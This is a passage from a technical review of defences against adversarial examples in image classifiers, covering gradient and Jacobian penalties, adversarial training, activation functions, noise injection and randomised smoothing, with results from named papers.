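The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance on CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy, and it did much better than the penalty on g, as expected from the loophole. Adversarial training barely changed the distance on CIFAR-10, but this result reflects the baseline more than adversarial training in general.

On MNIST the average norm of J fell by a factor of 4.4, from 0.14 to 0.0315, but the distance grew by a factor of only 1.66. If distance scales roughly as the margin divided by the norm of J, the margins must have shrunk by a factor of about 2.7. Much of the reduction in J probably came from the scores shrinking overall, which does not make the network more robust.

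Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested FGSM, which gave a similar ranking, and JSMA, which changes one influential pixel at a time. Under JSMA, the Jacobian penalty was ahead on CIFAR-10 but behind the input-gradient penalty on MNIST. They did not use PGD or a gradient-free attack, so their results don't rule out gradient masking.

The input-gradient penalty in that table comes from Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Their main test used transferred examples, which an attacker makes on one network and then tries on another. Networks with the penalty resisted examples made to fool all the other networks, across several datasets, architectures and attacks. This is an easier test than a white-box attack, because the perturbation follows a different network's gradient. They also found that examples made to fool the penalised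 networks fooled the other networks too, and that people rated the resulting mistakes as more understandable. So the penalty changed which features the network relied on, whether or not it is a good defence.

### The comparison with PGD training

Finlay and Oberman ran the most demanding of these small-image tests. They trained a ResNeXt-34, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and compared their penalty with the seven-step adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. For l-infinity attacks they penalised the squared l1 norm of g. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, the gradient-free Boundary attack and LogBarrier, which was designed to get past gradient masking, and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. The table gives accuracies, converted from their error rates.

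| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| PGD training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

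The penalty clearly improves robustness, raising accuracy at 8/255 from about 1% to 41%. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, which would be unlikely if the gradients were misleading. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five percentage points, but at 8/255 that figure holds only for the network trained at 2/255. The network trained for the larger budget leads by nearly 13 points, though its clean accuracy is 7 points lower.

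The network trained at 2/255 is better evidence against the penalty, because it is more accurate than the network trained with the stronger penalty on clean images and at both budgets. With 1,000 images, though, its lead of 1.7 points at 2/255 could be chance. Training with the penalty, however, took less than half as long.

For l2 attacks the ranking reversed. Fooling the network with the stronger penalty took a mean perturbation of 0.81, against 0.74 for the better adversarially trained one. But the penalised network's clean accuracy was only 79.7%, and the adversarially trained networks had trained against l-infinity attacks, so a fair comparison would have included one trained against l2 attacks. Finlay and Oberman also applied their penalty to ImageNet.

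### Why the choice of norm matters

J stretches different directions in the input by different amounts, called its singular values. A ten-class network has at most ten nonzero singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the spectral norm is the largest one. If one network has ten singular values of 2, its Frobenius norm is about 6.3 and its spectral norm is 2. If a second network has one singular value of 5 and the rest are zero, both norms are 5. A Frobenius penalty is smaller for the second network, although an l2 attacker can move its outputs two and a half times as far.

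A small Frobenius norm still limits the attacker, but the penalty also makes the network less sensitive in some directions that pose little danger and help to tell classes apart. Jakubovitz and Giryes suggested the spectral norm as an alternative, and noted that it takes more computation.

The Frobenius norm also includes changes that raise every score equally, which can't alter the decision. The cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko avoids this by penalising only the differences between rows of J, but it did worse than the Frobenius penalty in the DeepFool tests. The two penalties are closely related, because the sum of squared differences over all pairs of rows is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of J after the mean row is subtracted from each row. The gap in the results may therefore be due more to how strongly each penalty was applied than to its form.

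### Adversarial training as an operator-norm penalty

Penalising only the direction that J stretches most requires finding that direction first. The standard technique is the power method, which starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales it and repeats. For the matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal, each round multiplies the first entry of v by 9 and the second by 16, before rescaling. If the entries start out equal, their ratio after three rounds is 729 to 4,096, and v points close to the direction that J stretches by 4.

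Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that a version of PGD does the same thing. They used the operator norm, which generalises the spectral norm to other ways of measuring size:

‖J‖ₚ,q = max over ‖v‖ₚ = 1 of ‖Jv‖q

With p = q = 2 this is the spectral norm. Their theorem covers p and q equal to 1, 2 or infinity, and has three conditions:

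- The budget ε is so small that no ReLU switches on or off anywhere within it, which makes the network exactly linear there.
- The attacker maximises the lq distance between the scores for the clean image and those for the perturbed image.
- The attack's step size goes to infinity.

Under the first condition, a perturbation d changes the scores by exactly Jd. The attacker therefore maximises ‖Jd‖q over all d with ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε, and the maximum is ε‖J‖ₚ,q. To get the gradient, the attack multiplies by J on the forward pass and by its transpose on the backward pass. An infinite step makes the previous position negligible, so only the new direction remains after projection back into the budget. Each attack step is then one round of the power method, so training against the attack penalises the operator norm of J at each training image.

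Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that one-step adversarial training amounts to a gradient penalty, and this result extends the connection to many steps. It may also explain why the penalty on g falls short. The input gradient corresponds to one round of the power method, which usually leaves v some way from the most stretched direction.

Ordinary PGD training meets none of the conditions exactly, because it uses cross-entropy, small steps and a budget large enough to cross many ReLU boundaries. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately while J stays nearly constant within the budget. On CIFAR-10, they found that this held for adversarially trained networks but not for ordinary ones, so the theorem describes the end of training better than the beginning. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that PGD finds the true maximum. For some pairs of norms, such as l-infinity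 perturbations with l2 outputs, computing the operator norm is NP-hard.

The experiments support the theory. Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer network with a spectral-norm penalty on J and another with ten-step l2 PGD, choosing the penalty's strength to give similar clean accuracy (84.6% and 83.6%). The two were equally robust to a ten-step l2 attack at every budget tested, and a larger network gave the same result. A third network was trained with a data-independent penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weights. Its clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 80.4%, and it gained no visible robustness. A ten-step attack is modest by later standards, so the main contribution is the theory. The data-dependent penalty is also no faster than PGD training, because each round of the power method takes as much computation as a PGD step.

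### Penalties since 2025

Some recent penalties still act inside the network instead of on J as a whole. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* regularises a network to make its internal states move closer together, at an exponential rate ρ, as they pass through the differential equation. The exact condition involves the Jacobian of the equation at every moment. A sufficient condition that takes less computation uses only the weights, and requires each unit to damp itself strongly enough to outweigh its connections with all the others.

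Under PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.03, this penalty raised accuracy from 36% to 66% on MNIST and from 11% to 26% on the clothing images, with no loss of clean accuracy. Attacking the penalised MNIST network directly worked better than transferring examples from an unpenalised one, which is some evidence against gradient masking. However, the penalty was not compared with adversarial training, and 0.03 is about an eighth of the budget that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST in 2014. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from contraction, because with the chosen rate and running time, the guaranteed reduction in a perturbation's size is less than a fifth even if the condition is fully met.

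Martnishn did not attack the networks trained with DREG, the layer-by-layer penalty from June 2026. On average, they were 0.15 percentage points more accurate than networks trained with dropout and 0.27 points more accurate than those trained with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer's weights can stretch a vector, but neither difference was statistically significant. DREG did significantly better than weight decay and an input-gradient penalty, by about a third of a percentage point. Its largest advantage, 1.29 points over the average of the alternatives, was on 3,500 MNIST digits with 40% of the labels corrupted.

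Researchers have also applied Jacobian penalties to language models. Because text is discrete, the penalty applies to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input inside the model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) describes such regularisers as usually needing less computation than adversarial training but possibly being less effective against targeted attacks. In March 2026 Mumcu and Yilmaz proposed adversarially aligned Jacobian regularisation for language-model agents, which penalises sensitivity only in the directions that an attack would use.

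*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) applies a similar restriction. The method finds a small set of vulnerable directions during each forward pass and penalises the network's response along them, without computing a derivative with respect to the input. Training takes as much computation as 2.8 steps of PGD, while 40-step adversarial training takes nearly nine times as much. The resulting networks match the robustness of 3-step training up to a relative l2 budget of 0.02, and of 40-step training up to 0.012. At larger budgets, multi-step adversarial training is more robust.

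## Gradient penalties at ImageNet scale and the role of the activation function

Finlay and Oberman had already applied a squared l2 gradient penalty to ImageNet, but neither they nor others had come close to the best adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports coming within five percentage points of it with a penalty very similar to the earlier ones. The paper attributes most of the improvement to the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input.

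### The objective and the main result

For each unperturbed training image, the loss is

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁

where L is the cross-entropy, g the input gradient and ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 is there because ImageNet preprocessing divides pixel values by it, so a pixel change of ε becomes ε/σ at the network's input. The quantity (ε/σ)‖g‖₁ is therefore the familiar first-order gain of an l-infinity attacker. Weights of 0.8 and 1.2 strike the balance that equal weights would strike at a budget of 6/255.

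Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used Swin-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how nearby patches relate. They started from an ordinarily trained copy and trained it for 100 more epochs (passes through the training set) with double backpropagation. They compared this with Liu and colleagues' 2023 adversarial training recipe, then the state of the art, which makes three PGD steps per update. Both runs used the same data augmentation, but the double backpropagation run had half the learning rate. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

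| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255 the penalty gives 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly better clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy almost closes at the smaller budgets, but the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255, and one trained for 1/255 or 2/255 would probably do better there. Under 100-step PGD the gap stays below ten points at every budget up to 32/255.

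An ordinary training step needs two passes through the network and took 0.75 seconds per batch. The penalty needs five passes and took 1.85 seconds. Three-step adversarial training needs eight passes and took 2.94 seconds, so the penalty took 63% as long. The time saved would be much larger compared with the seven-step version of Mądry and colleagues, which needs 16 passes.

Training on FGSM images takes even less computation, at four passes, and to first order it does the same thing as the penalty. But it failed in the way the 2017 experiments would suggest. By epoch 57 the FGSM-trained Swin-B classified 52% of FGSM images correctly but only 9.78% of images perturbed by 100-step PGD, a collapse that never occurred in the penalised network.

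The ImageNet comparison is more reliable than the one on CIFAR-10, which looks even better for the penalty but has a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small residual network reached 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy with the penalty, against 69.81% and 42.05% with three-step adversarial training. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) reports 85.23% and 51.37% for a network of similar size trained with DAJAT, a more elaborate form of adversarial training.

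### Checks for gradient masking

Because the penalty shrinks the gradient that PGD follows, a high score under PGD alone would prove little, and AutoAttack is the better test. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues added several checks of their own on the penalised Swin-B:

- Doubling the iterations of every AutoAttack component except Square Attack raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 percentage points.
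- Adding an attack with a different loss and an untargeted boundary attack raised it by 0.08 points.
- Perturbations made on the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, while 100-step PGD on the penalised network itself left 54%.
- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew.
- PGD steps along the l2 gradient direction, kept within the l-infinity budget, left 65%.

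The transfer test is the most informative of these checks. If the penalised network's gradients were misleading, perturbations computed on a network with reliable gradients should have worked better against it than perturbations computed from its own gradients, but they worked much worse. The l2 check adds little, since l2 steps are a poor choice under an l-infinity budget.

The CIFAR-10 figures also suggest that the penalised network does not mask its gradients. Its accuracy was 7.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, close to the 6.8-point drop for the adversarially trained network. Masked gradients should have produced a much larger drop. The evidence is good but incomplete, because no one designed an attack specifically for this penalty.

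### Swapping the activation function

Swin-B uses the smooth activation function GELU, while much of the earlier work on gradient penalties used ReLUs. A ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. Far from zero, all three functions are nearly equal.

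To isolate the effect of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced every ReLU in a trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a GELU or a SiLU. This reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the altered networks for three epochs, and also trained the ReLU version for three more epochs with the same random seed. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or three-step adversarial training, keeping the recipe and penalty strength the same across activation functions. They also froze the statistics of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals, so that these could not adapt differently in each network.

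| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23.2 points with the penalty and 1.0 point with adversarial training. The penalty looks nearly equivalent to adversarial training in a comparison using only GELU networks, but ineffective in one using only ReLU networks.

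The ReLU network failed partly because the penalty was far too strong for it. It misclassified 83% of ordinary images, and a weaker penalty would surely have done less damage. Finlay and Oberman got 41% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty on a ResNeXt, an architecture that normally uses ReLUs. The swap therefore shows that a ReLU network can't fit this penalty at the strength needed to compete with adversarial training, not that gradient penalties are useless on ReLU networks.

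### Why a kink defeats a penalty on slopes

A unit with one input x and output φ(2x + b) has a slope of 2φ′(2x + b), where φ is the activation function and b is an adjustable bias. Suppose 2x + b is 0.1 and the penalty is the size of the slope. With a ReLU, the slope is 2. Lowering b by 0.2 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to 0, but gradient descent on the penalty doesn't change b, because the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero on either side of the kink. With a SiLU, the slope is 1.10 and its derivative with respect to b is about 1, so gradient descent lowers b. Lowering b by 0.2 reduces the slope to 0.90.

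With ReLUs, the gradient of the penalty lacks information about the activation function's second derivative, which is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined and software sets it to zero. Training can still reduce the penalty by shrinking weights, but this also weakens the signals that the network needs for classification. When an update pushes a unit across its kink, the penalty jumps by an amount not reflected in the gradient.

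*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) derived this for deep networks in general. A penalty on the gradient of a ReLU network's scores has zero derivative with respect to every bias. Penalising the gradient of the cross-entropy does affect the biases, but only through the prediction error p − y, the same loophole that weakens double backpropagation.

Training averages the penalty over a batch of images, which smooths out the jumps but does not correct the computed gradient. If a thousand images each have a jump at a slightly different value of b, their average penalty looks like a gentle slope, but the derivative that the software returns is the average of a thousand zeros. Etmann expected the smoothing to make the jumps matter little in practice, and his experiment used a toy network with 13 hidden units fitted to a sine curve. The collapse of the ReLU ResNet-50 suggests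 that the incorrect gradient matters a good deal when the penalty is at full strength.

Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) tested the explanation most directly in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*. They penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights instead of the pixels, and measured clean accuracy instead of robustness. Without the penalty, ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet with either ReLU or GELU. As the penalty weight increased to 0.1, the GELU network's accuracy rose and the ReLU network's fell.

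They then altered only the second derivative that the software uses for each activation function. Their "augmented ReLU" has the same output and slope as a normal ReLU, but its second derivative is a narrow bell curve centred on zero instead of zero everywhere. Their "diminished GELU" is a normal GELU with its second derivative set to zero. With the penalty, the augmented ReLU nearly matched GELU, and the diminished GELU did about as badly as ReLU. Since neither change affects what the network computes, this rules out explanations based on GELU's shape or expressive power, at least for penalties on weight gradients. The same substitution could be tested with input-gradient penalties to see whether it affects robustness, and the experiment would need few resources.

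Dauphin and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation works with both activation functions. It obtains similar information by taking a finite step and measuring the gradient again. Because a finite step can cross kinks, the second measurement can reflect what changes on the other side. Finlay and Oberman also estimated their penalty with a finite step, which may partly explain why it worked as well as it did.

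### What the optimiser contributed

Networks with smooth activations also needed a suitable optimiser and a gradual start to training. In publicly available Swin-B networks, the l1 norm of g averages 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training, so a penalty applied to an ordinarily trained network must reduce it about a hundredfold to match adversarial training. Much of that change comes early, when the penalty's gradients are very large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a non-adaptive optimiser, or too high a learning rate at the start, made even smooth networks collapse at the required penalty strength. They used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and raised the penalty's weight gradually over the first five epochs.

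They gave no accuracy figures for these failures, so it is hard to say how much each setting matters. They also didn't tune the settings separately for the ReLU network, so some of its deficit could come from a learning rate that suited GELU better. Given the bell-curve experiment, I would not expect tuning to recover all 23 points, but it might recover some.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports a similar difficulty with its penalty, which acts on a few sensitive directions. With the Adam optimiser and a fixed penalty weight, robustness improved but clean accuracy fell by 1–2%. To remedy this, the paper readjusts the weight at every step to keep the penalty and the ordinary loss at roughly the same scale.

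### How much curvature is best?

Adversarial training does not differentiate the slope in this way, which is consistent with the activation function having little effect on it. Yu and colleagues compared common activation functions on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 networks trained with DAJAT and tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. GELU and ReLU gave similar robust accuracy (51.69% and 51.37%), while Swish gave only 48.08%. On ImageNet, Swish, also called SiLU, had been slightly better than ReLU, so smoothness in itself does not seem to improve adversarial training reliably.

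How sharply the function bends did matter. Yu and colleagues measured this by the maximum second derivative, which is 0.5 for Swish and 0.8 for GELU. Replacing Swish, x · sigmoid(x), with the steeper x · sigmoid(14x) raises the maximum to 7. With this change, robust accuracy rose to 54.79% and clean accuracy rose from 82.53% to 87.24%. Robustness peaked when the maximum was between 4 and 10 across two datasets, two architectures and three kinds of adversarial training, though each setting had only one training run.

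The same range probably would not suit a gradient penalty. Dauphin and colleagues tested versions of GELU with increasingly sharp bends. With their penalty, accuracy fell as the bend got sharper, but without it, accuracy did not change. A sharp bend confines the second derivative to a narrow band around zero, so few units have useful second-derivative information at a given moment. The best activation function for adversarial training could easily be a poor one for gradient penalties.

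### A stronger penalty and the remaining gap

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also varied the penalty's weight λ on Swin-B, giving the cross-entropy a weight of 2 − λ. They started each run from the network trained at λ = 1.2 and continued for 30 epochs. Robust accuracy rose from 51.58% to a high of 52.48% at λ = 1.4, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. The gap to adversarial training narrowed to 3.64 points. Some of the gain may come from the extra epochs. Even if the larger penalty accounts for all of it, the gain is small relative to the loss in clean accuracy, which suggests that too weak a penalty is not the main reason for the gap.

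A more likely reason is that the penalty applies only at the image itself. On unperturbed validation images, the two robust networks look almost the same:

| Swin-B training | Average l2 norm of g | Average curvature of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial training | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Curvature here means the fastest rate at which the gradient g changes as the image moves, measured by the spectral norm of the matrix of second derivatives. Along the line from a clean image to its attacked version, the gradient, curvature and loss all grow faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. Another test compared the loss at random points within the perturbation budget with a straight-line interpolation between them. The average error was 2.3 times as large for the penalised network.

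If this explanation is right, penalising the gradient at perturbed images should help, and it did, slightly. Ten more epochs with Gaussian noise on the images raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. For the adversarially trained network, one further epoch with the penalty added at adversarial images raised robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. These runs were too short to put a firm limit on what combining the penalty with perturbed images could achieve.

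### Direction instead of size

The gradients of robust networks differ from those of ordinary ones in more than size, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to find out which differences cause robustness. Adversarially trained networks, for example, have many more near-zero entries in the green channel of g. But doubling the penalty on the green channel lowered robust accuracy from 51.66% to 51.38% and slightly lowered clean accuracy, so the green-channel pattern is probably a by-product.

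In robust networks, the gradient is large where the image has edges, with a correlation of about +0.56 between gradient size and edge strength on a logarithmic scale. In the ordinary network the correlation is −0.45, so its output is most sensitive to changes in flat regions. To test whether this pattern matters, the researchers trained a Swin-B to align its class gradient, the derivative of one class's score with respect to the image, with a map of the image's edges. The added loss term measures cosine similarity, which depends only on the gradient's direction.

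This network reached 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255, with 76.80% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is a little over 60% of what adversarial training achieves, although its training term neither uses attacks nor penalises the gradient's size. Training may still have made the gradient smaller, so the experiment shows that alignment can produce robustness, but not that gradient size is irrelevant.

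Two failed versions, tested on ResNet-50 with GELU, help narrow down what is responsible. One aligned the loss gradient with the edges. The other aligned the saliency map, which is the largest absolute value of the class gradient across the three colour channels at each pixel.

| What training aligned with the edges | Cosine similarity reached | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
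| Nothing (ordinary training) | – | 75.05% | 1.04% |
| Loss gradient | 0.00 | 74.21% | 1.21% |
| Saliency map | 0.96 | 74.43% | 2.80% |
| Class gradient | 0.74 | 57.51% | 25.46% |
| Nothing (adversarial training) | – | 59.38% | 38.22% |

The loss-gradient version never learned the alignment, so its result can't show whether alignment improves robustness. The saliency version, which used the gradient's absolute value, learned the alignment almost perfectly but gained hardly any robustness. Its gradient was large at the edges but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, which the absolute value hid. Edge strength is never negative, so matching the signed class gradient to it forces neighbouring entries to agree in sign. The smoothness of the gradient across the image therefore seems to matter more than its concentration on edges. The natural next test would be to smooth the gradient without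 any reference to edges. *DeepDefense* (2025) has since applied alignment inside the network, matching gradients to features layer by layer.

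## Training on noisy inputs

Adding noise to training images also penalises a network's slopes, without computing a derivative with respect to the image. Some methods add noise only during training and others also add it when the network is in use, and the two cases need different tests.

### From noise to a penalty

Let ξ be a list of independent Gaussian numbers, one per pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. To second order,

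L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + g·ξ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ ξᵢ ξⱼ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. As before, g·ξ averages to zero. The product ξᵢξⱼ averages to zero for two different pixels and to σ² for a pixel with itself, so only the diagonal of H remains:

average of L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + ½σ² · Tr(H)

Tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a squared-error loss, L = ½ Σₖ (yₖ − tₖ)² with outputs y and targets t, differentiating twice gives

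Tr(H) = ‖J‖²_F + Σₖ (yₖ − tₖ) · Σᵢ ∂²yₖ/∂xᵢ²

The first term is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which Hoffman and colleagues estimated directly. The second is the curvature of each output times its error, and it can be negative. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows why the second term can be dropped when the noise is small. The best network then predicts the average target for each input, up to a correction of order σ². The average error for each input is therefore also of order σ², so the second term adds only order σ⁴ to the loss. This argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit those averages, but it doesn't require individual errors to be small.

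The expansion also leaves out fourth-order and higher terms. These could matter, because noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) measured the remainder in networks with noise in every layer and found it smaller than the main term, at least at the start of training. On photographs of house numbers, networks trained with the explicit penalty had nearly the same test loss throughout training as those trained with noise. Camuto and colleagues also showed that adding noise to a hidden layer has the same effect, but with the Jacobian of the output with respect to that layer.

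Noise avoids two problems of explicit gradient penalties. In the earlier one-weight example of double backpropagation, where the output is wx, noise adds exactly ½σ²w² to the loss. This term stays positive when wx = t, where the double backpropagation penalty is zero. Noise also works with ReLUs. Noisy copies of an image fall on both sides of a kink, so ordinary backpropagation captures information about the biases that double backpropagation misses.

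### The penalty fades on confident examples

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which weights the penalty by the network's uncertainty. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the simplest case, logistic regression, which is a linear model for two classes. With weights β and predicted probability p, each example adds

½σ² · ‖β‖² · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%. Camuto and colleagues obtained the same factor for each class of a deep network, along with terms that link pairs of classes.

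Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the model more confident. If an example has a score of 2, p is 0.88. Doubling all the weights raises the score to 4 and p to 0.98. This quadruples ‖β‖², but p(1 − p) falls from 0.105 to 0.018, so the penalty falls by about a third even though an attacker still needs the same perturbation.

The formula somewhat exaggerates this weakness. Wager and colleagues found it generally accurate but too low for very confident predictions. For example, if the score is 4 and the noise gives it a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives a penalty of 0.035, while the exact value is about 0.068. The formula is too low because some noisy copies land where the model is unsure or wrong, and a second-order expansion around the original image does not capture their loss.

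### Random noise against a chosen direction

In a linear model with 3,072 inputs, the score w·x and ‖w‖ = 1, an l2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change the score by 0.5 by moving the image along w. Random noise of the same length is usually nearly perpendicular to w, so it typically changes the score by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. The attacker's change is about 55 times as large, the same factor as under an l-infinity budget.

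If the image's margin is just under 0.5, the attacker always succeeds. Random noise with σ = 0.5 on every pixel value, a total length of about 28, changes the answer in only 16% of draws. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, noise that strong nearly hides the picture.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this ratio grows as the square root of the number of inputs, and extended the result to non-linear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat around the image. They also considered an attacker confined to a random subspace, who needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum if the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. An earlier calculation, in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), found that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerates random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest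 adversarial perturbation that fools it. This is less than √2500 = 50 largely because the calculation allows only 1% of random draws to change the answer.

The same arithmetic limits what noise can do during training. Suppose each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has one bad direction in which the prediction flips at a distance of 0.5. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, eleven times that distance, but its component along the bad direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Crossing the boundary therefore takes a five-standard-deviation draw, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws, or once in 70 passes through the training set. Adversarial training searches for that direction at every step. Noise still penalises the slope in the bad direction, but only as part of a penalty summed over all directions. This fits Gu and Rigazio's 2014 result, in which input noise raised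 the distortion needed to fool a network by only 9%.

### Noise alongside a Jacobian penalty

Noise could also help by extending an explicit penalty to points away from the training images. In *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022) attribute adversarial vulnerability partly to the empty space around the training data, where networks can place their boundaries almost anywhere. They trained networks with a Jacobian penalty in three ways: on the training images alone, with extra unlabelled points made by adding strong Gaussian noise to those images, and with Gaussian noise injected into the hidden layers. The table gives the average DeepFool distance as a percentage of the image's norm. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

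| Training | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Imagenette distance | Imagenette accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty | 561% | 3.56% | 88.01% | 2.57% | 85.52% |
| Penalty and unlabelled points | 1,083% | 3.98% | 87.78% | 2.73% | 85.29% |
| Penalty and injected noise | 1,582% | 4.42% | 87.24% | 4.21% | 86.93% |

Injected noise increased the distance by 24% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on Imagenette, with little change in clean accuracy. Unlabelled points helped less and doubled the training time. Both additions also improved accuracy under FGSM and PGD, measured on images the network had classified correctly before the attack. On Imagenette, adversarial training gave a distance of 4.82% with 83.06% clean accuracy, and the penalty with injected noise came fairly close to that distance.

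The MNIST distances cannot be true minima. A perturbation of 561% has more than five times the image's norm, but replacing the digit with one from another class takes a change of at most about twice that norm. DeepFool must have greatly overestimated the minimum distances, probably because the networks' sigmoid units masked the gradients.

The ranking also depended on the penalty. Paknezhad and colleagues repeated the comparison with a penalty that takes less compute, which measures how much the output changes between an image and a few noisy neighbours. Unlabelled points then did better than injected noise on MNIST (46.29% against 23.51%) and CIFAR-10 (3.29% against 1.39%), and the two were about equal on Imagenette. But the CIFAR-10 network with injected noise had 91% clean accuracy, against 84% for the one with unlabelled points, so it was probably regularised much less. The study also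 has no network with injected noise and no penalty, so its results can't isolate the effect of the noise.

### Randomised smoothing

In those experiments the noise stops when training ends, and the finished network gives the same answer to the same image every time. A designer can also keep the noise at test time and take a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f chooses most often for noisy copies of the image. If f chooses the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation with an l2 norm below

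R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change g's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability, so it turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.84 into about 1. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if f picks the top class for 90% of noisy copies and 1.16 if it does so for 99%.

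The proof uses the classifier that a given perturbation d would hurt most. Adding d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖d‖. Among all classifiers that choose the top class with probability p_A before the shift, the worst is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to d. After the shift, it chooses that class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖d‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This limit is the same for every direction of d, so the class probability under random noise gives a guarantee against the worst direction.

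The radius R is also a case of the margin bound m/K. Two later papers cited by Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any f, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability of a class has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The difference between two classes then has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by 2/σ gives R. Smoothing therefore gives a large network a small global constant, which multiplying the norms of its layers could not do.

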